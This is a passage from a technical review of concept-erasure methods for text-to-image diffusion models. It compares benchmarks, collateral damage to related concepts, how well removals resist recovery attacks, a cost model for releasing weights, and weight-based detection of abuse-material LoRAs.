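EraseBench also includes some sensitive targets, with well-chosen related concepts that the model should keep. For "nudity" the concept to keep is the Venus de Milo, for "bikini" it is gymnastic clothing, and for "blood" it is veins. The paper gives only the combined score for these, so readers can't tell whether a model can still generate the Venus de Milo after erasing "nudity".

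### Faults in pictures of the right thing

CLIP can recognise a tiger even when its legs join its body in the wrong place, so the team used two further measures to detect such problems.

Gecko breaks a prompt into questions and has a model answer them from the picture. After MACE removed "cat", the prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the landscape without the tiger. CLIP would mark that picture as a failure, but Gecko also shows which part of the prompt failed. Over 6,246 pairs of pictures and prompts, the average score for concepts that should have been kept fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. On questions about whether visually similar objects were present, the original model scored 89.0%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%.

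The second measure scores visible faults using a model from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). Annotators marked the spots where generated pictures looked implausible and rated each picture on five-point scales, including one for plausibility. The model, trained on their answers, predicts a heatmap of the faults in a new picture and an artifact score, where higher means fewer faults.

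| Target removed | Original | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 87.7 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| Goat | 83.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Goldfish | 84.2 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| Lock | 85.2 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 66.2 |

UCE keeps neighbours recognisable almost as often as the original model does, but after it removed "cat", the artifact score dropped by 15 points, slightly more than with the other two methods. UCE did best in the other three rows, though it still lost between 6 and 10 points. The aesthetic score from the same scoring model doesn't always fall when plausibility does. After UCE removed "lock", the aesthetic score rose slightly, from 76.7 to 78.5, while the plausibility score fell.

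The faults include animals with misaligned body parts, subjects cut off by the edge of the picture or drawn much too small, garbled text, and overall blurriness. Heatmaps for the same prompt show that the location and severity of the faults vary between methods. The team didn't use the artifact score on artists' styles because it wasn't trained on them, and a score that penalises implausible anatomy would presumably not work for images in Picasso's style.

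To check the automated scores, the researchers showed 11 people from their own institution 50 pairs of pictures each. Each pair had one picture from the original model and one from the model after UCE, in random order, and all the pictures were of concepts that UCE was supposed to keep. Participants chose which picture had better overall quality, which had less noticeable distortion and which better matched its label, or answered "neutral". They preferred the original model on quality and distortion. Their answers on matching the label were closer to neutral, which fits UCE's good recognition figures. Nine other people gave similar answers about AdvUnlearn. The groups were small, but their answers support the main finding that UCE's pictures mostly show the right concept but at lower quality.

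### Protecting more, or removing more

One possible remedy is to add the damaged concepts to the retain set. EraseBench tested this for "cat", adding visually similar animals one at a time. Images of related animals improved, but they were still worse than before the edit, and distortions persisted. Adding unrelated concepts, such as houses, boats and elephants, didn't prevent the faults. Cats also began to reappear in the images, and each similar animal added made this more likely.

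The team shows this with example pictures and gives no numbers, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. The trade-off goes in the same direction as in the two-dimensional example, where retaining the tiger left more of the cat.

Changing the anchor didn't reliably help either. The team redirected Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat to "internet meme", and pictures of related concepts still had faults. Both anchors are general categories, which Bui and colleagues found work less well than closely related concepts, so a better anchor might have worked.

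Surprisingly, removing a concept along with others can damage image structure less than removing it alone, provided the added concepts are related to it. In the visual-similarity test, removing a concept alone gave pictures an average artifact score of 71.9. Removing its synonyms as well improved the score to 78.3. Removing it with unrelated concepts gave 71.4, so the improvement didn't come simply from removing more concepts.

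The paper doesn't test why. A model that has lost "cat" but still responds normally to "kitten" may have conflicting responses to very similar embeddings, so that a nearby word such as "lynx" gets a mixture of both. Removing the whole cluster would then make the response more consistent. Still, 78.3 is below the original model's scores in the table above. The artifact score also measures only how well-formed a picture is, so it would rise if the wider edit made the model draw a flawless dog instead of a lynx. The wider target is still worth trying, since adding synonyms takes little work, but a developer should check separately that the lynx is there.

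### SEE: combinations of objects and attributes

EraseBench's related concepts are mostly single nouns, but people also ask for objects with particular attributes, such as red cars and wooden benches. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), a benchmark built from such combinations. It covers 79 everyday objects, which Wei and colleagues later used too, sorted into 11 categories such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and can add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or omit any of these attributes. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all.

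If the target is "car", all 64 car prompts should stop producing cars, and every other prompt should work as before. The researchers tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four pictures per prompt. CLIP classified the pictures, and three visual question-answering models answered questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Results from the four models were within about 3 points of each other for the first two columns below, which show CLIP's figures.

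| Method | Target and its variants still recognised | Content to keep still recognised | Attribute on the wrong object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

Every method lost at least a quarter of the content it should have kept, and the losses were greatest for prompts close to the target concept. Removing "cup" cut recognition of wine glasses from 91% to 47% with UCE and to 41% with SPM. In the example pictures, removing "blue couch" also stopped the models from drawing a blue chair, and removing "large bed" stopped them from drawing a red clock, which shares neither a word nor a shape with the target.

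SPM came last on both removal and preservation with all four judges, though it usually trailed ESD by only about a point. Its design is nevertheless among the more surgical ones, since it compares the prompt with the target's name to decide how strongly to act. A prompt like "small red rubber cup" may weaken that match enough to let the target through, but that wouldn't explain the harm to other content. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that removes too little of its target does little damage to other content.

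*EMMA* reports very different preservation figures from SEE, although it used the same objects and base model. In *EMMA*, UCE kept randomly chosen objects recognisable in 93.4% of pictures and objects similar to the erased one in 86.0%. *EMMA* tests preservation with plain names, while 63 of SEE's 64 prompts per object add attributes, which surely explains part of the difference. The teams also used different classifiers and settings. The percentages therefore mean little outside their own benchmark. The ranking is more dependable, since UCE preserves objects better than ESD and MACE in SEE, *EMMA* and EraseBench.

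#### Attributes that move to another object

The last column of the table comes from prompts that name two objects, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", given to a model edited to remove "couch". The model often drew the plant blue instead of in its usual colours. This is attribute leakage, the same fault that produced a blue dog when Semantic Surgery removed a car but not its colour.

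Saha and colleagues looked at the cross-attention maps for a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird. In the original model, attention to "wooden" fell on the bench. After the edits removed the bench, that attention moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

Diffusion models make this mistake even without editing, so the original model scores 35.0%. The edits add 17 to 26 points. Size had the highest leakage of the three attributes, at 67% to 76% for the four methods in the breakdown, but it was already at 55% in the original model, perhaps because it is hard to say whether a doughnut counts as large. Colour is better evidence of the edits' effect, with leakage rising from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

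Developers can't detect this fault with one-object prompts. Testing "a beach" after removing nudity, for example, doesn't show what happens to the rest of the scene when a prompt contains both nudity and something harmless.

#### Subtypes that survive

SEE also tests for edits that are too narrow. The researchers removed a category by name and then prompted the model for its members. After UCE removed "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced a vehicle in 94.2% of pictures, compared with 95.7% before the edit. In seven of the 11 categories, members still appeared in more than 80% of pictures with all six methods. Removal worked somewhat better for kitchen items and small indoor objects, but they still appeared in more than half of pictures.

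These edits damage other content while barely suppressing what the developer wanted to remove. One remedy is to list the concept's members and remove them all. Saha and colleagues tried this with 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", and found that removing them one at a time suppressed the plain object much more effectively than removing them together. They didn't report how this affected other content, but 63 successive edits could damage it considerably.

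SEE covers only objects. It leaves out people, styles and nudity, and it uses only attributes that a program can check easily.

Tests like these have not displaced FID. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, use SEE's and EraseBench's prompts to test whether a target comes back, but still measure preservation by FID. They combine the two as the harmonic mean of

A = 1 − (recovery rate / 100) and B = 1 / (1 + log(1 + FID))

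The logarithm makes the combined score rather insensitive to image quality. With a recovery rate of 10%, a rise in FID from 15 to 20 lowers the score only from 0.41 to 0.39.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Reviewing 20,000 images per model by hand is impractical, so all these benchmarks use software to judge them, and each kind of software misses different errors.

A detector that checks only for the target content will count a ruined image as a success. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* shows that NudeNet labels an image safe even when a strong intervention has reduced it to noise. The researchers instead use a vision-language model, which can process both text and images, to classify each image as irrelevant, safe, partly in violation or fully in violation. Irrelevant images don't count as successful removals. This is a clear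 improvement, but the "irrelevant" group mixes collapsed images with good ones that contain no person. The success rate also includes partial violations, so it overstates how often the content is fully removed.

Classifiers can be wrong about the concept itself. In EraseBench, CLIP recognised a seal in 53% of the original model's seal pictures and in 74% after UCE had supposedly removed seals. CLIP was probably dividing the originals among labels such as "fur seal" and "sea lion", since the edit is unlikely to have improved the seals. The paper also says that removing "goat" with Receler wiped out the ibex, and example pictures support this, but CLIP's recognition of ibexes only fell from 46% to 45%. *TILDE* (2026) treats a classifier's result as unreliable on its own, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the concept is present and the CLIP score to check whether the rest of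 the scene still fits the prompt.

Structural faults are even harder to measure. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 475 generated pictures with one obvious fault each, such as an extra finger, merged limbs or an impossible reflection, and matched most of them with ordinary photographs. They asked 20 vision-language models whether each image had a fault, where it was and what was wrong. People answered the same questions almost perfectly.

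Gemini 3.1 Pro detected a fault in 99.4% of the faulty pictures, but it answered all four questions about a picture correctly only 53.3% of the time. It also flagged half of the real photographs as faulty. GPT-5.4 never flagged a real photograph, but it detected only 4.6% of the faults. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best balance at detecting whether a picture had a fault, catching 83.4% of the faulty pictures and correctly passing 93.3% of the real photographs. These models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

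An unreliable judge can still compare two models if its error rates are known. The gap it reports is roughly

reported gap = (share of faults caught − false alarm rate) × true gap

If an edit made another 10% of a model's pictures faulty, the measured rise would be about 5 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, about 7.7 with Flash Lite, and less than half a point with GPT-5.4. A developer who used GPT-5.4 would conclude that the edit was harmless. The false alarm rates here come from photographs and may be different for generated pictures, so they are worth measuring on a few hundred of the model's own.

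### A short test procedure

These results suggest a test that a small team could run in a few days.

1. **List what to test before editing.** For each target, write down its synonyms and subtypes, then concepts to keep at several distances. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* uses eight near, eight middle and eight far concepts per target. For nudity, the near ones should include the harmless cases that make the retain set hard to write, such as classical sculpture. Add things that look like the target or usually appear with it, even if their names are unrelated.
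2. **Drop what the original model can't draw.** If it fails on a concept before the edit, a failure afterwards proves nothing.
3. **Generate matched pictures.** Use the same prompts and seeds for both models, and include prompts that name two objects and give one of them a colour. *TILDE* uses 20 prompts per concept and eight pictures per prompt, which comes to nearly 10,000 pictures for 60 concepts. With 160 pictures per concept, a difference of less than about 9 points on any single concept could be chance, though matched seeds help.
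4. **Score the pictures on separate questions.** Is the requested thing there, does it have the right attributes, and is it well formed? Put blank and collapsed pictures in a group of their own, so that they don't count as successful removals.
5. **Have people check a sample.** Show them pairs in random order without saying which model made which, as the EraseBench team did, and use their answers to estimate the automated judge's error rates. For medical or artistic pictures, the reviewers should include someone who uses them.
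6. **Report the worst results by name.** An average of 65% for similar objects sounds tolerable until someone asks Receler's edited model for a lynx.

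## Making the removal hold, and what that costs

A developer removing cats from a model might accept losing the lynx too if the removal were permanent. Researchers designed some of the most damaging methods, including AdvUnlearn, to resist attempts to bring the target back, so lasting removal may require that damage.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two kinds of edit. One steers the model away from the target when a prompt asks for it, but leaves the model able to draw it. The other makes pictures of the target unlikely whatever the prompt, which should last longer but may also affect nearby concepts. The researchers removed ten objects and three painting styles with seven methods, then tried to bring them back.

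Two of the seven methods, gradient ascent and Task Vector, are blunt. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the target. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction from the copy's. STEREO, like AdvUnlearn, trains the model to resist attempts to recover the removed content.

| Method | Target recognised, ordinary prompts | Target recognised, strong recovery test | Unrelated concepts recognised |
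| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts, so testing with those prompts shows almost nothing about durability. The three methods that held up in the recovery test also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. But the tradeoff between durability and damage varies a lot across methods. ESD-u has half the recovery rate of ESD-x and preserves unrelated concepts almost as well.

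A removal that holds up in one test may also fail in another. In a different kind of test, STEREO's edited models produced the target in 21.2% of pictures, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model and 62.1% for UCE.

Seven methods are too few to show that damage causes durability. An edit could also do damage that contributes nothing to durability.

### Training against recovery

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, introduced AdvUnlearn. Its training alternates between two steps. A search first finds an input c_r that brings the target back in the current model. The program then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

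ℓ_ESD(θ, c_r) + γ ‖ε_θ(z_t, c_k) − ε_θ*(z_t, c_k)‖²

The first part is ESD's objective, applied to c_r instead of the target's name. The second part is a retain term for harmless prompts c_k, with weight γ. This cycle repeats 1,000 times.

ESD suppresses one phrase, while AdvUnlearn suppresses every new input the search finds. Those inputs probably share features with harmless prompts, so each round can make harmless pictures a little worse. The researchers saw this when they left out the second part of the formula. FID worsened from 18.2 with plain ESD to 26.5, although the recovery rate for nudity fell from 73% to 43%.

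They then added a retain set of 243 prompts naming ordinary objects. That brought FID back to 19.9, but the recovery rate rose to 65%. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net worked much better, with a recovery rate of 21% and an FID of 19.3. The retain set was essential there too, because plain ESD on the text encoder gave an FID of 59.1.

Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for objects and styles, but the removal of nudity held better as the researchers trained more layers.

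A language model screened the retain prompts and dropped any relevant to the target. This protects the removal, but when the target is nudity, the screening could easily drop "person", which is probably the word that most needs protection.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), short for "search thoroughly enough, robustly erase once", separates the search from the removal. The first stage only looks for weaknesses, producing a series of increasingly strong inputs that revive the target. The second stage fine-tunes the model once against those inputs, using anchor concepts to limit the damage. The edit still has to cover many inputs besides the target's name. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstands a test that defeats AdvUnlearn, but that STEREO also reduces image quality.

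### What happens to "person"

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied how these edits affect concepts that co-occur with the removed one, such as the person in a nude picture. After AdvUnlearn or STEREO removed nudity, the prompt "a person" often failed to produce one. Removing Van Gogh could also remove stars, and removing the tench, a freshwater fish, could remove fresh water.

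They call the concepts worth keeping CARE, for "co-occurring associated retained concepts", and measure their survival with a CARE score. For each target they choose one such concept, w*, and generate S pictures from prompts that ask for it. CLIP then compares each picture x_s with w* and with a set O of unrelated object names from COCO:

CARE = (1/S) Σ_s 1[CLIP(x_s, w*) ≥ CLIP(x_s, w) for every w in O]

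The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If CLIP matches 94 of 100 portraits to "person" rather than to names like "bench" and "umbrella", the score is 0.94.

The table shows results after nudity removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The recovery rates come from the strongest test Kim and colleagues used, with five pictures for each of 88 prompts. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) is an early fine-tuning method.

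| Method | Recovery rate | CARE score for "person" | An edit that beats it on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 57% | 0.97 | – |
| SPM | 38% | 0.96 | None |
| ReCARE | 11% | 0.94 | None |
| MACE | 62% | 0.95 | SPM |
| FMN | 52% | 0.95 | SPM |
| ESD | 53% | 0.89 | ReCARE |
| UCE | 45% | 0.83 | ReCARE |
| RECE | 40% | 0.83 | ReCARE |
| AGE | 27% | 0.79 | ReCARE |
| AdvUnlearn | 65% | 0.36 | ReCARE |
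| STEREO | 20% | 0.11 | ReCARE |

Only SPM and ReCARE, the researchers' own method, are not beaten by another method on both CARE score and recovery rate. SPM's CARE score is 0.02 higher than ReCARE's, but its recovery rate is more than three times as high, so few developers would choose it.

In this test, AdvUnlearn did worse than the unedited model at both resisting recovery and preserving "person". MACE did too, but by margins small enough to be chance. STEREO fits the expected trade-off, since it resisted recovery fairly well but lost most of its ability to generate people. ReCARE had a lower recovery rate than STEREO and kept "person" almost as well as the unedited model, which suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed.

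#### How ReCARE chooses what to keep

To build its retain set, ReCARE generates 500 pictures of the target, finds the 50 words in CLIP's vocabulary that best match each picture, and keeps the 100 words that come up most often. For nudity, this list includes "person", but also "naked", which should be removed, and "scarlett", which is irrelevant.

To sort them, the program measures how much of each word's embedding e lies outside the target's direction e_c:

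r(e) = ‖e (I − e_c e_cᵀ)‖

A word with a small r is close to the target, and one with a large r is mostly unrelated to it. The program groups the words into six clusters and discards the clusters with the lowest and highest average r. A second pass removes words still associated with nudity, such as "stripped" and "body". Between 40 and 70 words remain, including "person", "woman" and "posture".

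Training then uses this list, D, twice. A retain term holds the model to its old predictions for prompts about these words. The removal term also uses D, as an anchor:

‖(ε_θ*(z_t, D) − ε_erase) − ε_θ(z_t, H)‖²

H contains the word "nudity" and the inputs that STEREO's search found, and ε_erase is the average of their directions. The edited model therefore learns to respond to "nudity" roughly as the original would respond to the harmless words, minus the target's contribution. AdvUnlearn and STEREO don't choose their retained words from pictures of the target. ReCARE takes about half an hour, while AdvUnlearn takes nearly 22 hours.

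Sorting the words improves removal as well as preservation. When Kim and colleagues used all 100 words unsorted, the recovery rate rose from 11% to 27% and the CARE score fell from 0.94 to 0.88. In another experiment, they changed only the anchor words in STEREO and counted how often a detector found someone in pictures of "a person". The rate was 44% with ImageNet labels, 64% with "person" and 92% with "figure". They give no recovery rates for these versions, so "figure" may have weakened the removal. Still, much of STEREO's damage seems to come from its anchors rather than its resistance to recovery.

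#### How far to trust these results

Kim and colleagues tested their own method, ReCARE, on "person" and nine other words, such as "woman" and "mannequin", all from the list of words it trains the model to keep. The prompts for "person" all ask for portraits, so a score of 0.94 doesn't show that the model can still draw a swimmer or a patient.

The scores are also imprecise. AGE scores 0.79 in one of the paper's tables and 0.56 in another, while RECE scores 0.83 and 0.96. When the researchers increased the weight of ReCARE's retain term by half, the CARE score fell from 0.94 to 0.82, although a heavier retain term should protect "person" better. Differences of about 0.1 are probably not meaningful.

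To check that the score doesn't depend on CLIP, the researchers repeated it with SigLIP, a similar image-text model. The results don't support their claim that the ranking is consistent and AdvUnlearn is still the weakest. In their table, AdvUnlearn ranks first at 0.80, ahead of even the unedited model at 0.47, while STEREO ties with UCE at 0.28 and beats ESD. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.26.

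Some of the paper's combined scores also don't match its published formula, which averages the pairwise products of the scores for resistance to recovery, match with everyday captions, and CARE. By that formula, SPM and MACE should get 0.67 and 0.39, but the table gives them 0.30 and 0.10, respectively. ReCARE would still come first with 0.76, but SPM would move up to second.

Better support comes from human evaluators, who checked whether the pictures contained a person, stars or fresh water. Their counts agreed well with the CLIP-based scores (a correlation of 0.905). STEREO was an exception, because its pictures often contained people who were so degraded that they were barely recognisable. Its score of 0.11 therefore reflects ruined figures as well as missing ones. Saha and colleagues show example pictures in which several edited models fail to draw a person after nudity removal, so the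 basic problem doesn't depend on Kim and colleagues' scoring.

The recovery rate for AdvUnlearn also varies between teams. Its own developers measured 39% for nudity in their strongest test, Kim and colleagues 65%, and Saha and colleagues 68%. Kim and colleagues also found nudity in 24% of its pictures for the ordinary versions of the test prompts, but in only 1% under a weaker recovery test. This is odd, because a test meant to revive nudity should produce at least as much of it as the ordinary prompts do. AdvUnlearn clearly doesn't reliably survive a strong test, but how badly it damages "person" is less certain.

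#### ESD's claim from 2023

For nudity and objects, these tests clearly refute Gandikota and colleagues' claim that users could not circumvent ESD. In Kim and colleagues' strongest test, ESD lowered the recovery rate only from 57% to 53% for nudity and from 98% to 95% for the tench. Saha and colleagues measured 86% for nudity after ESD and 85% before it. The claim is better supported for Van Gogh's style, for which the two teams measured 13% and 27%, compared with about 65% for the unedited model. Two of ESD's developers, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, helped write the study by Lu and colleagues that recovered most of what ESD-x had removed.

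### Two attempts at both aims

PARSE, which Saha and colleagues published in July 2026, chooses which words to keep by measuring the difference between the model's prompted and unprompted noise predictions for every word in the text encoder's vocabulary. Words that steer the picture in nearly the same way as the target become candidates for removal. Candidates whose sample pictures don't consistently show the target are then taken off the list, so removing "apple" doesn't remove "fruit". All words not marked for removal go into the retain set.

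PARSE then turns both lists into directions in the space of cross-attention values, with the target's directions as the columns of E and the retained ones as the columns of R. It first takes out of E anything that R also uses, then removes what is left:

E ← orth((I − R Rᵀ) E), P = I − E Eᵀ

Here orth makes the columns perpendicular and of length one. Multiplying a value vector by P removes its part along E and leaves the retained directions unchanged. Next, PARSE searches for inputs that still bring back the target. It adds a new direction to E only if enough of that direction lies outside the ones already removed and the ones it must protect, so the addition shouldn't degrade anything on the retain list. It repeats this process up to five times.

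The formula can't work as written with a retain set that averages about 40,000 words, because those words would leave no unused directions. PARSE presumably protects only the words' main directions, so the protection would be approximate.

The results look very good. In the strongest test for nudity, PARSE had a recovery rate of 3%, and its FID of 14.24 was almost identical to the unedited model's 14.23. The other figures show how much recovery rates depend on who measures them:

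| Method | Recovery rate for nudity, Kim and colleagues | Recovery rate for nudity, Saha and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 57% | 85% |
| ESD | 53% | 86% |
| UCE | 45% | 71% |
| RECE | 40% | 47% |
| AdvUnlearn | 65% | 68% |
| STEREO | 20% | 5% |
| ReCARE | 11% | 11% |
| HiRM | – | 9% |
| Semantic Surgery | – | 6% |
| PARSE | – | 3% |

Each team ranks its own method first. They disagree about whether STEREO or ReCARE holds better, but agree that both hold much better than ESD, UCE or AdvUnlearn. The low figure for Semantic Surgery is hard to reconcile with Saha and colleagues' own description of it as mostly vulnerable to such tests. PARSE's one-time analysis of the vocabulary takes about five hours on eight powerful GPUs, but each removal afterwards takes about 11 minutes.

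AVCE, from October 2026, starts from a different worry. Deng and colleagues argue that a model can resist every test prompt and still be able to draw the target, because most edits only cut the link between the words and the picture. AVCE therefore edits self-attention as well as cross-attention. It searches around the target's embedding for weak points and combines them into one anchor. It then applies a closed-form edit there, using a formula like UCE's with an added term for the weak directions. In self-attention, it shrinks the directions along which the target appears:

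W′ = W (I + κΣ)⁻¹

Σ summarises the target's visual features in that layer, and κ sets how strongly to shrink them. Finally, AVCE fine-tunes the two kinds of layer in turn and checks each kind separately so that neither masks what the other still produces. It uses neutral prompts as the retain set.

On SDXL, three recovery tests brought nudity back in 12–15% of attempts after AVCE, compared with 65–77% after STEREO and 66–79% after AdvUnlearn. Deng and colleagues also checked the image network without prompts. A classifier's average confidence that the target was still there was 0.21 for AVCE and at least 0.65 for every other method. A second measure from the same check is hard to interpret because they define it as similarity to the target but treat higher values as better.

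The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. When Deng and colleagues tried to remove ten objects from SDXL at once, a classifier still recognised the targets in 72% of the pictures that the STEREO-edited model made from ordinary prompts. STEREO had barely worked, so its recovery rate is weak evidence of whether a successful removal would last. UCE and RECE left no recognisable targets, but only because the models had collapsed.

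AVCE also worsened FID, from 11.9 to 14.9 in the object test. Neither AVCE nor PARSE has a published CARE score, and Deng and colleagues didn't test whether a user could restore the target by training the edited model further, which is a serious gap for an open-weight model.

### Deciding whether to release

A developer has to weigh what an edit fails to stop against what it ruins. Suppose that for every 1,000 harmless requests, a model gets 10 attempts to bring back the removed content. One ruined harmless picture costs 1 unit, and one harmful picture costs h units. The total is then

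cost = 10 × (recovery rate) × h + 1,000 × (share of harmless pictures ruined)

In an invented example, a narrow edit has a recovery rate of 40% and ruins 4% of 1,000 harmless pictures, while a broad edit has a recovery rate of 20% and ruins 40% of them. The developer can also withhold the weights, which prevents the harm but loses all 1,000 harmless pictures.

| Cost of one harmful picture (h) | Narrow edit | Broad edit | Withhold the weights |
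| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 | 420 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 1,040 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,040 | 4,400 | 1,000 |

The narrow edit is the best option when h is below 180, the broad edit when h is between 180 and 300, and withholding the weights when h is above 300. For ordinary adult nudity, most people would choose a low h and therefore the narrow edit. For sexual images of children, h is so high that halving the recovery rate isn't nearly enough, and the developer shouldn't rely on either edit to justify releasing the weights.

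A better method changes this more than a different balance between narrow and broad would. An edit with a recovery rate of 10% that ruins 5% of harmless pictures would have a total loss of h + 50. That is lower than the loss from either of the other edits for any h above about 3, and releasing the weights would give the lowest loss until h reached 950.

A recovery rate describes a test, not the share of real users who would succeed. Open weights are also riskier than the formula implies, because one person who restores the content can share the restored model with everyone else. But withholding the weights rarely means losing every harmless picture, since the developer can still offer the model as a hosted service, with output filters as a second layer of protection.

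### Checking for illegal abilities without making illegal images

A developer can't measure the recovery rate for sexual images of children, because trying to generate such an image is illegal in the United States and several other countries, whatever the reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing this material, lists automatic assessment of models as an open problem.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, found a way to assess one kind of model file without producing any pictures. The team comes from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a child-safety organisation. They examine the LoRAs that people train and share to specialise an image model. The method, called Gaussian probing, starts m times from random noise ν_j and runs the model with the LoRA Δ for T steps. It uses no prompt and never decodes a picture. Instead, it records the activity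 H in one of the network's inner layers and averages it:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σ_j (1/T) Σ_t H^(t)(Δ; ν_j)

The result is a fingerprint of how the LoRA changes the model's internal processing. A simple classifier, trained on fingerprints from LoRAs whose training data is known, predicts whether a new LoRA was trained on harmful material.

The researchers first tried this on legal content, with 1,000 LoRAs trained on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the settings and held back whole datasets for testing, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar dataset. Reading the raw weights sometimes gave better scores than Gaussian probing, but the researchers traced that advantage to clues about which dataset a LoRA was trained on.

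They then tested LoRAs made for child sexual abuse material, which they accessed through authorised organisations. According to a press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, the method identified these with 100% accuracy. The release also cites more than 1.5 million US reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024.

A platform could use this to check files as users upload them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that such checks could spare investigators from generating the material and provide evidence that someone specialised a model to produce it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a second detector that also works from the weights.

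But Gaussian probing only detects whether someone trained a LoRA directly on harmful pictures. It doesn't cover abilities that come from combining several harmless-looking LoRAs. A developer releasing an edited base model needs a test that works on models with a concept removed, and Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't try Gaussian probing on those. A base model that has never seen an illegal image may still be able to combine what it learned from legal pictures of children and of adult nudity. For now, developers have to test legal stand-ins such as adult nudity, as Stability AI does, and allow for the possibility that these tests miss something.
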